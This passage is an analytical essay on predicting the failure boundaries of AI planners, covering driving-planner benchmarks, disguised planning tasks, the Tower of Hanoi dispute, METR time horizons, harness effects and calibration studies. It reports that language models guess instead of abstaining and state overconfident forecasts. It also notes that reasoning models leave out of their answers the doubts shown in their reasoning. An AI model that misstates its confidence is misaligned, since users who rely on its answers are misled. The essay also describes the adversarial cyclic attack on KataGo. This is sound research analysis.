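| Planner | Type | Score on ordinary scenes | Score on interPlan | Collisions avoided | Goal lane reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92 | 42 | 100% | 0% |
| IDM+MOBIL | Rules | 75 | 31 | 80% | 52% |
| DTPP | Learned | 73 | 25 | 93% | 33% |
| GameFormer | Learned | 75 | 11 | 87% | 30% |
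| Urban Driver | Learned | 50 | 4 | 47% | 30% |

PDM-Closed, which had won a nuPlan competition, follows the centre line of its lane. It generates candidate paths by shifting that line sideways and varying the speed, then drives the one with the best score. It can't change lanes, so anyone who had read its design could have predicted the zero in the last column. At accident sites it stopped behind the wreck, which is a visible failure. Its design also explains why it did worse with jaywalkers than a simpler rule-based planner. It evaluates only the next two seconds, and in two scenes a collision was unavoidable by the time the pedestrian came within that range.

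The learned planners' failures were harder to foresee. Some drove into other vehicles or off the road, while another tended to stop and get stuck. But DTPP was the only one of the eight planners to score above zero at accident sites, though it scored only 18 out of 100. It changed lanes ahead of the stationary cars, although its training data must have contained few crashed vehicles, if any. This is a small example of a planner coping with something that nobody had encoded.

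Another learned planner got past a parked car by luck, because it failed to follow a bend in the road. An engineer who looked only at the scores would have counted this as competence.

Hallgarten and colleagues also let a language model choose among five manoeuvres, such as merging left or overtaking, and had PDM-Closed carry out the choice. The score rose to 53 with the smaller of two Llama models and to 48 with the larger, but with GPT-3.5 it was 40, slightly worse than PDM-Closed alone. GPT-3.5 was the best of the three in construction zones and by far the worst at squeezing past parked cars. These language models are now very old, but the results count against predicting a planner's limits from the size of its model.

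Two years later, Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026), in *RAD-LAD*, traced much of PDM-Closed's trouble to a line of code that made it generate its basic paths only at the first step of a drive. The programmers had left a comment beside that line as a reminder to find other occasions for replanning. The team made the planner replan at every step, let it use neighbouring lanes (including the oncoming one), rewarded progress towards the destination, and relaxed some rules when the road was blocked. Its interPlan score rose from 42 to 72. Adding a planner based on a language model raised the score only to 74.

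This is good evidence that a written model makes the boundary clearer. The researchers could read where the limit was, and when they removed it, the boundary moved roughly where they expected. They argue that many supposedly hard scenes are hard only for a planner that can't change lanes. However, they knew what kinds of scene interPlan contained, so the score of 72 does not show how their planner would handle surprises that nobody has described. The planner is also not purely a set of written rules, because some of its candidate manoeuvres come from recordings of human drivers.

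Many recent planners combine rules with learning, which may make their limits harder to predict. *Mosaic* (2026) reports that two planners each scored zero on interPlan's crashed-car scenes. Someone who knew the limits of both would have predicted zero for a system that combined them, but it scored 29.8.

Eighty scenes are also very few. *World Models as Adversaries* (2026) adds another 80, made by applying eight human-designed templates to each of ten starting scenes. A planner that passed all 160 could still fail on nearly 2 per cent of such scenes.

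### Planning problems in disguise

Researchers can change the words of a problem given to a language model while keeping its logic the same, an experiment that is difficult with driving policies. Suppose one rule is that a truck can drive from one city to another if it is in the first city and a road connects the two. In the disguised version, random strings replace "truck", "drive", "road" and every other meaningful name. An explicit-model planner searches the same states in both versions, so the disguise does not affect it. If a language model does worse on the disguised version, the drop indicates how much it relied on the names' meanings.

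PlanBench, a test that Valmeekam and colleagues published in 2023, includes puzzles about stacking up to five blocks, with solutions of at most 16 steps. Early language models could not solve even these reliably, and disguising the names in the puzzles made the models fail almost completely. Many researchers concluded that the models matched familiar patterns and could not plan.

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, repeated the test with much harder problems. They generated 360 new tasks in eight domains, including stacking puzzles with up to 477 blocks and plans of more than 1,000 steps. Each language model had one attempt per task and no tools, and a separate program checked whether every step of its plan was legal. The researchers compared the language models with classical (explicit-model) planners. The strongest of these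 planners was Scorpion Maidu, a winner at the 2023 International Planning Competition, which had 30 minutes per task. A 2026 revision of the paper includes Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Planner | Plain tasks solved (of 360) | Disguised tasks solved (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

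When the problems were disguised, GPT-5 solved about a quarter fewer, but Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 6 per cent fewer and nearly matched the classical planner. The old conclusion that language models cannot plan no longer holds for problems of this kind.

The disguise does not isolate reasoning perfectly, because a model may recognise a familiar puzzle from its structure. Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning showed that it often identified four of the eight domains despite the random names, and never the other four. Its total fell by seven tasks in each group, from 104 to 97 and from 141 to 134, whereas it should have lost more on the unrecognised domains if recognition were supporting its performance. The model also wrote much longer reasoning for disguised tasks and sometimes reached its output limit, so part of the drop may come from the effort of tracking random strings.

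Planners with similar total scores can have very different boundaries. Scorpion Maidu solved all 45 problems about moving passengers by lift, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 36 on the plain versions. On the problems about planetary rovers, Scorpion Maidu solved 31 and Gemini 16. But Gemini solved 44 of the problems about making sandwiches for children with allergies, and Scorpion Maidu only 23. A person would probably not find the sandwich problems so much easier than the lift problems.

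When a classical planner runs out of time or memory, it returns no plan, and any plan it does return obeys the written rules. A language model, however, may return hundreds of steps with an illegal one in the middle, without signaling an error. The checking program can catch the illegal step, but only because someone has written down the rules.

None of these tasks departs from the written rules. If the rules do not mention floods, a plan that sends the truck down a flooded road will pass the check whichever planner wrote it. A language model might know from the word "road" that roads can flood, but the disguise removes that clue. A learned planner could use the meanings of words to notice what its designers left out, so a drop in performance on disguised tasks isn't purely a defect.

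### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

Plan length seems like a natural guide to where a planner will fail. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee et al., June 2025) used puzzles of increasing size to test language models that write out their reasoning before answering. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for $N$ disks takes $2^N - 1$ moves. The models handled small stacks but began to collapse at seven or eight disks, which seemed to show the sudden failure that pessimists about finite models expect.

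Critics replied that the test had measured the wrong thing. The models had to print every move, and a 15-disk Tower of Hanoi solution has 32,767 of them. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) describes a preliminary test in which several models instead wrote a short program to print the solution. They did so with very high accuracy, using fewer than 5,000 tokens (fragments of text). The comment also points out that a long solution need not be difficult, since each move follows from a simple rule.

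However, output limits cannot explain the whole collapse. Shojaee and colleagues reply that they left out stacks of more than 12 disks because of these limits, and that with eight disks the first wrong move typically came at about move 40 of 255, when the model still had plenty of room for output. Both sides can be right, because a model can have learned the method and still make a mistake while carrying out hundreds of steps.

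A steady rate of slips can also look like a cliff. Suppose a model makes each move correctly with probability 0.99, independently of the others. It solves the puzzle with probability

$$P(N) = 0.99^{\,2^N - 1},$$

which is 53 per cent for six disks, 28 per cent for seven and 8 per cent for eight. The model is no worse at any single move in the larger puzzle. Success falls so fast because each extra disk doubles the number of moves. Real slips are unlikely to be independent, but the calculation shows that a collapse on a chart may depend on what its horizontal axis measures.

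Another reply concerned River Crossing, a relative of McCarthy's puzzle about missionaries and cannibals. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) notes that the researchers had asked models to solve some starting positions that have no solution. A scoring program that accepts only a list of crossings would fail a model for correctly answering that the puzzle is impossible, which makes the planner's boundary appear closer than it is.

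More recent models have gone well past 255 moves. In the study by Corrêa and colleagues, GPT-5 wrote a valid 1,729-step plan for one of the lift problems. That doesn't show how often it would succeed at such lengths, but it rules out a general ceiling of one or two hundred moves. The practical lesson of the dispute is that when a language model used as a decision aid fails to produce a complete plan, asking it for a program instead may work.

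### How amateurs can beat KataGo

Go, like chess, has rules that a finite model can represent completely. KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, is programmed with those rules and searches through possible moves. It uses a neural network to evaluate positions, and this learned evaluation turned out to be unreliable in some positions.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), researchers trained a program specifically to beat KataGo. In its best-known method, the cyclic attack, the program gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo tends to treat the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. The attack can work even when KataGo examines ten million positions before each move, so searching longer does not reliably prevent it. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned to play the attack without a computer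 and won convincingly against several superhuman programs.

A strong human player would see the danger to the ring, so neither KataGo's overall strength nor how hard the position is for people predicted this failure. Millions of ordinary games had not revealed it either, presumably because strong players rarely play that way.

KataGo's developers tried to fix the weakness by training the program on positions from the attacks. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tests how well this worked. A retrained attacker won 65 per cent of its games against the version from December 2023. The developers added positions from that attacker to KataGo's training, and the researchers then trained a new attacker, which used a larger, oblong ring. It won 56 per cent of its games against the version from May 2024, which searched 16 times as many positions per move. These win rates are lower than the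 original attack's, and the researchers think the defence may have narrowed the range of attacks that work. But the positions were still easy for a person to play correctly.

This is the strongest evidence for a murky boundary, but the attackers were trained only to beat KataGo, so their win rates show that it has a weakness, not how often an ordinary user would encounter it. A Go student who uses KataGo to review games may never meet such a ring, but a military planner's opponent has every reason to look for a similar weakness. Explicit-model planners can also be attacked, and with less effort. An enemy who had read PDM-Closed's code could often make it fail by parking a van across its lane, without training anything.

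The attacks also support the case for testing. An automatic search found a weakness that nobody had suspected, and people could then describe it in a sentence and teach it to one another. But the description went out of date when the developers retrained the program, whereas a description of a limit written in code stays accurate until someone edits the code.

### A slope instead of an edge

The word "boundary" suggests a line with success on one side and failure on the other. Measurements of AI agents, language models that carry out long computer tasks, show something closer to a hillside. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a tracker run by a nonprofit evaluation group, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a human expert. For each model, METR fits a curve to its successes and failures. In simplified form, the probability of success on a task of length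 $t$ is

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $h$ is the 50 per cent horizon, the length at which the model should succeed half the time, and $\beta$ determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

For Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, METR put the 50 per cent horizon at 16 hours or more and the 80 per cent horizon at about 3 hours. If the 50 per cent horizon is exactly 16 hours, $\beta$ is about 0.83. On that curve, success falls from 80 per cent on 3-hour tasks to 20 per cent on 85-hour tasks, a 28-fold range in length. The upper part of the range is extrapolation, since METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its set of tasks. Even with 3-hour tasks, a user who gives the model ten of them should expect about two failures and has only an 11 per cent chance of seeing none.

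A model's average success rate can fall gradually as tasks get longer, even if it always succeeds or always fails at many individual tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The outcome of most of these tasks was therefore quite predictable from the model's earlier attempts, though not from the task's length.

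Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found another problem with using task length as a guide. His analysis of 228 tasks and 26 models indicates that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for the models than tasks that take 2 minutes. Progressing from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for a model than progressing from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

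The type of task matters even more. In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) reported that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software work, partly because the models perceived the screen poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. A user who knew only that a model could handle an hour of programming would badly misjudge its ability to do kitchen tasks.

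The steepness of the slope is uncertain. METR (2026) examined its own statistical assumptions in March and found that most reasonable alternatives lower the 50 per cent horizons of recent models and often raise the 80 per cent ones. Both changes would make the slope steeper.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, reports a new round of METR's measurements. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new round adds much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. The models remained weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, its staff considered none of the designs useful. A program can check most coding tasks automatically, which makes them easier both to train on and to measure.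 The boundary is therefore best mapped where the models are strongest, but many decisions that people want help with fall outside those areas. The technology writer Ramez Naam similarly argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data on work inside OpenAI and Google, that benchmark horizons greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that models can complete.

### The software around the model

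A language model can't play a game or book a flight without other software, which engineers call a harness. The harness sends the model what is on the screen, carries out the model's choices and determines what the model can remember. In 2026, it turned out that changing the harness could move a model's boundary further than changing how hard the model reasoned.

The evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, in which the player must work out the rules and the goal. Scores depend on finishing the games and on using few actions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses. The Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations. GPT-6 Astra scored at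 most 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the adapter. The adapter result also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the Standard harness.

Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the adapter, compared with 35.2 per cent in the Standard harness. More reasoning did not always help, since low effort in the Standard harness gave only 17.5 per cent. The harness also affected an earlier model's results. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard got past the first level, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with OpenAI's own harness.

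This makes it easy to misjudge a model's limits from published scores. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrects a comparison that many outlets, including TNW, had printed. They had compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness. A company that buys a decision aid built on one of these models faces a similar problem. The supplier can change the memory settings without changing the model's name, and earlier tests may then no longer apply.

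The games are also evidence that a learned planner can cope with situations its designers did not describe. With the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the typical human player on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize cautions that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. The games therefore do not test how a planner would handle a flood that changes the rules halfway through a drive.

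Astra's play blurs the distinction between learned and explicit-model planners. In its notes, it recorded objects, coordinates and rules in its own compact code. When researchers also let it run programs, it wrote a route finder for a maze game, added rules for combat and moving guards, and wrote a second program to compare its predictions with what happened on the screen. In effect, it built an explicit model with a residual check. A person could read such a model and look for what it leaves out. But Astra's near-perfect scores came from the adapter, which also carries forward reasoning that ARC Prize cannot see.

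## Whether learned planners and their users can tell where the limits lie

If engineers cannot determine a learned planner's limits from its design, its users can still ask the planner how likely its plan is to work, or judge from its results on earlier tasks. A language model will readily give a percentage when asked, so the value of asking depends largely on how closely those percentages match how often its plans work.

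### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose a planner gives ten plans a 90 per cent chance of working and ten others a 50 per cent chance. Seven of the first ten work, and five of the second. *Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and the actual frequency of being right, so this planner is well calibrated at 50 per cent and 20 points too confident at 90. Let $\hat p_i$ be the stated chance for plan $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the plan works and 0 if it fails. The average overconfidence over all $N$ plans is

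$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat p_i - y_i) = 0.70 - 0.60 = 0.10.$$

A planner that gave every plan a 60 per cent chance of success would have no average overconfidence, but its user couldn't tell which plans to check. Researchers therefore also measure discrimination, often with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher stated chance than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. The 12 successes and 8 failures here form 96 pairs of one success and one failure. The success has the higher stated chance in 35 pairs, and 46 are ties, so the AUROC is $(35+23)/96$, or about 0.60. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

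Both measures are averages, as is the coverage that conformal prediction guarantees, so a planner can score well and still be confidently wrong in every rare flood.

Early results for language models were mixed. Kadavath and colleagues showed in 2022 that the right prompt could elicit a probability of being correct, and that this probability became better calibrated as models grew (cited in Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, *AbstentionBench*, 2025). Yin, Sun and colleagues tested 20 models, including GPT-3, in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2023) and found some ability to recognise unknowns, but considerably less than people have.

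### Questions with something missing

*AbstentionBench* tests whether a model declines to answer when it should. In one example, a vet has prescribed a dog 5 milligrams of prednisone per kilogram, and the owner asks how much to give her but doesn't mention her weight. A paper form with a box for weight would show that it was missing. A language model has no such box to prompt it, but it could in principle detect any missing fact, including one that no form designer thought of.

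The benchmark draws more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets and mixes them with answerable ones. Some rest on a false premise, and others concern events after the model's training. The researchers made further questions from mathematics and science problems by deleting everything before the final question. A model passes if it declines to answer, expresses doubt or points out what is wrong with the question.

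Kirichenko and colleagues found that models' ability to hold back from answering ranged from near perfect on one set of questions with no known answer to near zero on a set of medical questions. Size made almost no difference within the Llama family, even between models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters. Two models with extra training in reasoning held back 24 per cent less often on average than the models they were built from. They also did so less often in mathematics and science, where such training usually helps most.

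A simple calculation suggests one reason. If training gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, a guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right earns more than an honest refusal. If a wrong answer instead costs $c$, answering pays only when the probability $p$ of being right satisfies

$$p - c(1-p) > 0, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

With $c = 9$, a model should answer only if it is more than 90 per cent likely to be right. Kirichenko and colleagues likewise suspect that rewards for correctness push models towards definite answers. Some of their evidence comes from Tülu, a model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. It declined to answer less often after the stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers. For questions that lacked a key fact, however, the sharp drop came earlier, when the model learned to imitate example responses.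 The researchers suggest that those examples may have included too few such questions.

The reasoning models often expressed doubts in their written reasoning but left them out of the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports signs inside reasoning models that distinguished solvable from unsolvable problems, although the models' answers did not reflect the difference. A developer could show users the reasoning, but this would bring back the problem of false alarms. When Kirichenko and colleagues counted doubts in the reasoning as well as in the answer, they also found more doubts about answerable questions.

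A simpler remedy, giving models instructions that described when to decline to answer, worked fairly well. Models declined more often, without many more needless refusals. But the instructions covered the kinds of question in the benchmark, so the test shows little about how models handle kinds that the instructions don't describe. The models in the study, such as GPT-4o and o1, date from 2024 and early 2025. Another language model scored the answers, and its scoring was 88 per cent accurate on a sample that people had labelled.

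### Predicting success before an attempt

A planner also has to judge whether a possible task is too hard for it. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, gave language models 1,140 short programming tasks and asked separately for a solution to each and for the probability of success. Every model was overconfident, though most were better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would solve from tasks they would fail. Newer and larger models generally forecast no better than others, but among Anthropic's Claude models, the more capable ones were less overconfident.

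In a second experiment, each model received nine job offers in a row. A correct program earned a dollar and an incorrect one cost a dollar, so to maximise average profit, a model should have accepted any job it had a better than even chance of getting right. The researchers chose the jobs so that half were within the model's ability. Accepting them all would earn nothing on average, and perfect judgement would earn 50 cents per offer. The models' decisions were roughly rational given the probabilities they stated, but those probabilities were too high. After some failures, Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted only about half the jobs and began to make a profit, while GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many and roughly broke even. Sonnet did not get better at telling which jobs it could do, so its profit came from being more selective.

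The third experiment is the closest to a multi-step plan. Ten models repaired faults in real software, taking up to 70 actions per task and giving a new forecast after each one. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, most models' forecasts did not improve as the work progressed, and every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident. Sonnet's confidence rose quickly on tasks it went on to complete and slowly on those it failed. Its early forecasts therefore distinguished successes from failures better than its later ones, when it was confident about most tasks. A user who watched the percentage climb would have been reassured in both cases. Models that wrote out their reasoning did no better than the rest.

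Part of the measured overconfidence may come from the tests, because a justified forecast of success counts as overconfident when a test rejects a correct repair. The newest models in the study, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from late 2025. Later models can complete much longer tasks, but the more capable models in the study did not reliably make better forecasts, so new measurements are needed to tell whether later ones are still overconfident. Barkan and colleagues warn that calibration could improve rapidly.

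*The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025) found a similar weakness by asking models to write a question they could not answer. Nearly all of the models wrote factual questions they could clearly answer. None asked for something like the exact time it wrote the question.

People are not obviously better than language models at predicting their own accuracy. Barkan and colleagues cite an experiment by Cash and colleagues on trivia and hand-drawn pictures, in which language models usually did this at least as well as people. A pilot who distrusts an aid's confidence and relies on their own may gain nothing.

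### What people infer from a correct answer

Users more often judge an aid by its past answers. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how they do this in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* Each survey participant estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a certain question correctly, then saw the model's response to another question and could revise the estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 kinds of task. They trained a small language model on these judgements to predict people's revisions, and compared the predicted beliefs with the actual performance of eight models.

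People generalise from an AI's answers much as they do from a person's. If someone can do college physics, we assume that they can do arithmetic. Such inferences can be badly wrong for a language model. The 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 correctly worked out a footballer's position after several players had swapped places, then failed on an almost identical puzzle. Seeing the first answer had made people more confident that the model would solve the second.

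The researchers scored how well people's beliefs matched each model's performance, with a weight on wrong answers that works like $c$ above. GPT-4 matched people's expectations best when right and wrong answers counted equally, but came last when a wrong answer counted 99 times as much. The scores at that weight ran only from 0.379 to 0.392, and each rested on 500 sampled pairs of questions, so GPT-4's last place is weak evidence that a more capable model can be riskier to rely on, although it has attracted attention for suggesting this. The similarity between the models seems more informative than their order. With so much weight on errors, the score is close to the average probability people gave that a wrong answer was wrong, so for all eight models they would have given wrong answers roughly a 60 per cent chance of being right.

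Vafa and colleagues also prove that improving a model can lower its accuracy in use. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and its users notice this. They ask it 100 arithmetic questions and get 100 right answers. A second model can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Its users conclude that it is good at mathematics and ask it 100 questions of each of the three types. It gets the single-variable questions wrong and the other 200 right, so its accuracy in use is 67 per cent, although it can do everything the first model can. Whether its users are worse off depends on $c$. They have 100 more right answers and 100 more wrong ones, which is a net loss if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good.

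### Consultants and a misleading spreadsheet

The flight-planning experiment gave 30 pilots an aid with a known flaw, but it was too small to show that the aid led them into danger. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial with a similar design, involving 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. About half of them worked on a case designed so that GPT-4 would fail.

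The consultants had to advise a chief executive on which of the company's brands had the most growth potential. They had a spreadsheet of financial data and notes from interviews with insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed the answer. The researchers had tested the case to make sure that a consultant couldn't solve it by pasting the material into GPT-4. They randomly assigned people to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after a short training in how to use it. Graders who did not know the right answer scored how coherent and persuasive each recommendation was.

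| Group | Right answer | Average time | Coherence (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84% | 38 min | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 31 min | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 with training | 60% | 26 min | 7.3 |

Chance is very unlikely to explain either drop in accuracy. If using GPT-4 turned no wrong answers into right ones, it caused errors by 16 per cent of the untrained consultants who would have been right on their own, and by 29 per cent of the trained ones. If it did correct some answers, those percentages are higher. The training seems to have reduced accuracy further, though the evidence for this is weaker. It taught people to use the tool effectively, which may have encouraged them to use it where it failed.

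The mistakes were also hard for both the consultants and their readers to see. After adjustment for the consultants' earlier work and other factors, wrong recommendations written with GPT-4 scored about 7 for coherence, while right ones written without it scored about 6. A chief executive who judged the reports by their coherence would have tended to prefer the wrong ones.

The remaining consultants developed a new shoe through 18 tasks that suited GPT-4. With its help, they reached the last task sooner, and graders scored their work about 30 per cent higher. Dell'Acqua and colleagues call the boundary a "jagged technological frontier" because tasks that seem equally hard to people can lie on opposite sides of it. None of the consultants had a way to tell in advance which side a task was on.

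The journal published the trial in March 2026, but the consultants used GPT-4 as it was in April 2023. A current model might well solve the brand case, so the figures don't show where the boundary lies now. They are better evidence of how skilled people behave when a mostly useful aid is wrong, although users have since had three years to learn from such mistakes. The paper's replication had footwear designers regrade the shoe tasks but did not repeat the brand case. The evidence for the harmful effect therefore comes from one task, chosen to produce that effect, and the trial cannot show how often consultants meet such tasks.

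### A language model with a checker

If neither the planner's confidence nor the user's judgement is reliable, an alternative is to test the plan itself. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, propose a loop in which a language model suggests plans and separate programs check them:

1. The language model reads the problem and writes a candidate plan.
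2. If necessary, it translates the plan into a form that the checking programs can read.
3. Several programs, called critics, each check one aspect. One might simulate the plan step by step to confirm that every action is legal.
4. If a critic finds a fault, its comments go back to the language model, which writes another plan. The loop ends when every critic approves.

These critics resemble the ones that comment on a person's work, except that they review another program's. The case for them was strong when the paper appeared. Only about 12 per cent of GPT-4's plans on a set of standard problems worked. On graph-colouring puzzles, GPT-4 did worse when it criticised its own solutions, because it failed to recognise correct ones and moved on to wrong ones.

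Gemini 3.1 Pro's results undermine the claim in the paper's title that language models can't plan, but a checker can still catch the illegal plans that newer models write.

The gain from repeated attempts can be large. If each proposal works with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of finding a working plan within $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

If attempts were independent, GPT-4's old success rate of 12 per cent would give it an 85 per cent chance of solving a problem at least once in 15 attempts. Repetition alone would achieve less in practice, because a model may solve one problem on the first try and never solve another, though comments from the critics may make up some of the difference. Better proposals make it more likely that the loop finds a plan to approve, but a sound checker never approves a plan that breaks a written rule, however poor the proposals are.

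That guarantee covers only the written rules, so a plan that uses a flooded road will pass if the rules do not mention floods. In an invented example, 300 of 1,000 unchecked plans break a written rule, and ten of the other 700 use a flooded road. If the loop replaces the 300 with plans that follow the rules but use flooded roads at the same rate as the other 700, about 14 plans in 1,000 will fail, down from 310. But all 14 will have passed the check, and a user who has seen hundreds of approved plans succeed has little reason to inspect them.

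The loop can even discard knowledge that is missing from the checker's rules. Suppose a language model replaces the original search in Case 3, and the checker applies the original limits of no turbulence and no precipitation. The language model first proposes the western route, because summer storms in Texas often move. The checker rejects it for light turbulence. After a few more rejections, the loop settles on the eastern route between the two storm cells, which satisfies every rule. Learned knowledge could have made up for the missing variable here, but the checker's rules determined the route.

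Kambhampati and colleagues also suggest using language models to help write the rules. The language model drafts a description of the actions and their effects, and people correct it before any planning begins. The researchers compare this to building expert systems, with the language model in the role of the engineer who interviewed specialists. This could well reduce omissions, because a language model prompted to list what can close a road is likely to include floods. The researchers see an advantage in needing people only while the rules are being written. That helps with routine planning, but it also removes the person who might have noticed a flood on the day it happened.

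*Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) observes that the more popular approach is for a person to prompt the language model repeatedly until the plan looks right. The paper questions the value of this when the person can't verify the answer. The consultants could verify theirs, since 84 per cent of those without AI solved the case, but many of those using AI still accepted a wrong answer.

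### Assumptions in words

Unlike MYCIN or the flight planner, a language model can state what its plan assumes when asked, for example that the underpass is open or that the patient is not badly dehydrated. A driver can then phone to check the underpass, and a physician can check the patient at the bedside. This can save users from having to work out what is missing from a list of variables, as they must with an older aid.

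A list of a written model's variables is complete, but it leaves out anything the model does not represent. A language model's list can draw on anything in its training, but it may omit the assumption that matters, and it may not describe how the model arrived at the plan. Kirichenko and colleagues caution that even the reasoning a model writes before its answer may be misleading.

Their results are the closest evidence on whether such lists are complete, and they are discouraging. When a problem lacked a necessary fact, the reasoning models often invented one and treated this assumption as something the user had supplied. But the models in that test were not asked to list their assumptions, and the improvement from better instructions suggests that asking would help.

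Researchers could easily test whether a learned planner can identify the assumptions behind its plans. They could delete one important fact from each of 100 planning problems, ask for a plan and its ten most important assumptions, and count how often the deleted fact appears on the list. Without the limit of ten, a model could score well by listing every possible assumption, and users wouldn't read a list that long. Even a high score would apply only to the kinds of facts the researchers had thought to delete.
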